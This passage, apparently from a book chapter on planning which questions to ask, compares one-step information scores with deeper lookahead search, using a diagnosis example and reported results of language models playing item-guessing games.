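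Sengupta also found that a one-step score can often replace the search if it measures information about the hidden cause as well as the label. The doctor would score each observation by the information it gives about the disease and the blood type together. Blood type and scan then give 1 bit each and her original test 0.33, so she starts with the blood type or the scan, which together reveal the disease. On the noisy tasks, Sengupta combined this score with a rollout, which came within 0.003 of the three-question search and did about a twelfth of the work. On a noiseless version with seven questions, the score alone led to the right label 95.9 percent of the time, compared with 88.5 percent for the three-question search, and did about 1/6,600 of the work.

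Irrelevant details can mislead this method, but not exact search. If the doctor's description of the hidden cause also includes the patient's month of birth, asking for the month gives 3.6 bits, so the method ranks that question first. Sengupta proves that such a detail can reduce the payoff to zero, even with a rollout, while the exact value of every plan stays the same.

### When looking further ahead makes things worse

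A deeper search relies more heavily on the model of what each answer would mean. Suppose the doctor assumes that her two tests have independent errors, when in fact the second always repeats the result of the first. For the patient whose probability of disease is 0.6, she expects the plan in the first table of this chapter to be worth 84.7 after costs. It is really worth 81.0, because she learns nothing from a second negative result. The probability of disease is still 0.16, and she is wrong to wait. Under the one-step rule she would have treated him at once, which is worth 84.

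The same problem arises when language models rule out items too confidently. In *CA-BED*, Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026) ran Uncertainty of Thoughts with DeepSeek-V3.2 on the list of 111 items. It succeeded 60.4 percent of the time, barely more than the 57.7 percent for simple prompting. One mistaken reply could remove the right item for good. When they kept the same search but let an unexpected reply only lower an item's probability, success rose to 90.1 percent, and the games lengthened from about 7 questions to 13.

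Their own method, which looks two questions ahead and keeps probabilities throughout, succeeded 82.9 percent of the time on this list. On murder mysteries with five suspects, it scored 46 percent, compared with 33 percent for the repaired version. With three candidate questions and two replies each, it may have to evaluate 36 branches before every question. Arnould and colleagues did not test a version that looks only one question ahead, so the results do not show how much of the gain comes from the second step.

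The one-step method needs an accurate model too. When Choudhury and colleagues stopped removing items that conflicted with earlier replies and relied on the language model to take those replies into account, GPT-4o's success on animals fell from 93 to 25 percent. Kriz and colleagues found that a model trained on a list of only mammals had a success rate of 16.7 percent on animals in general, compared with 41.3 percent for a model trained on a varied list of the same size.

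Sengupta measured how well a three-question search performs when the answers come from a different family of language models than the one used to estimate its probabilities. Two families, Qwen and GLM, each answered 32 questions about the 111 items six times, and the program used the counts as probabilities. When the same family answered in the test, the search identified 48 to 50 percent of the items within seven questions. When the other family answered, it identified 18 to 19 percent. If all six original answers had agreed, a new answer contradicted them less than 1 percent of the time when it came from the same family, and 7 to 9 percent of the time when it came from the other. The program treated those answers as nearly certain, so one disagreement could eliminate the right item. A plan that allowed for either family and used the replies to infer which one was answering recovered most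 of the loss.

Planning further ahead can give worse results, even with an accurate model. In one of Sengupta's proofs, a program can ask four questions without penalty and replans after each answer. It always ends with the right prediction if it plans two questions ahead, but it is wrong in 1 case out of 29 if it plans three ahead, because the best plan for three questions can be a poor start for four.

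Limits on computing time can have the same effect. Sengupta's first three-question planner used the one-step choice whenever it ran out of time. Under a tight limit, it earned 0.028 less than a two-question search on the noisy tasks. The fix was to finish the two-question search first and keep its choice unless the deeper search found a better one in time.
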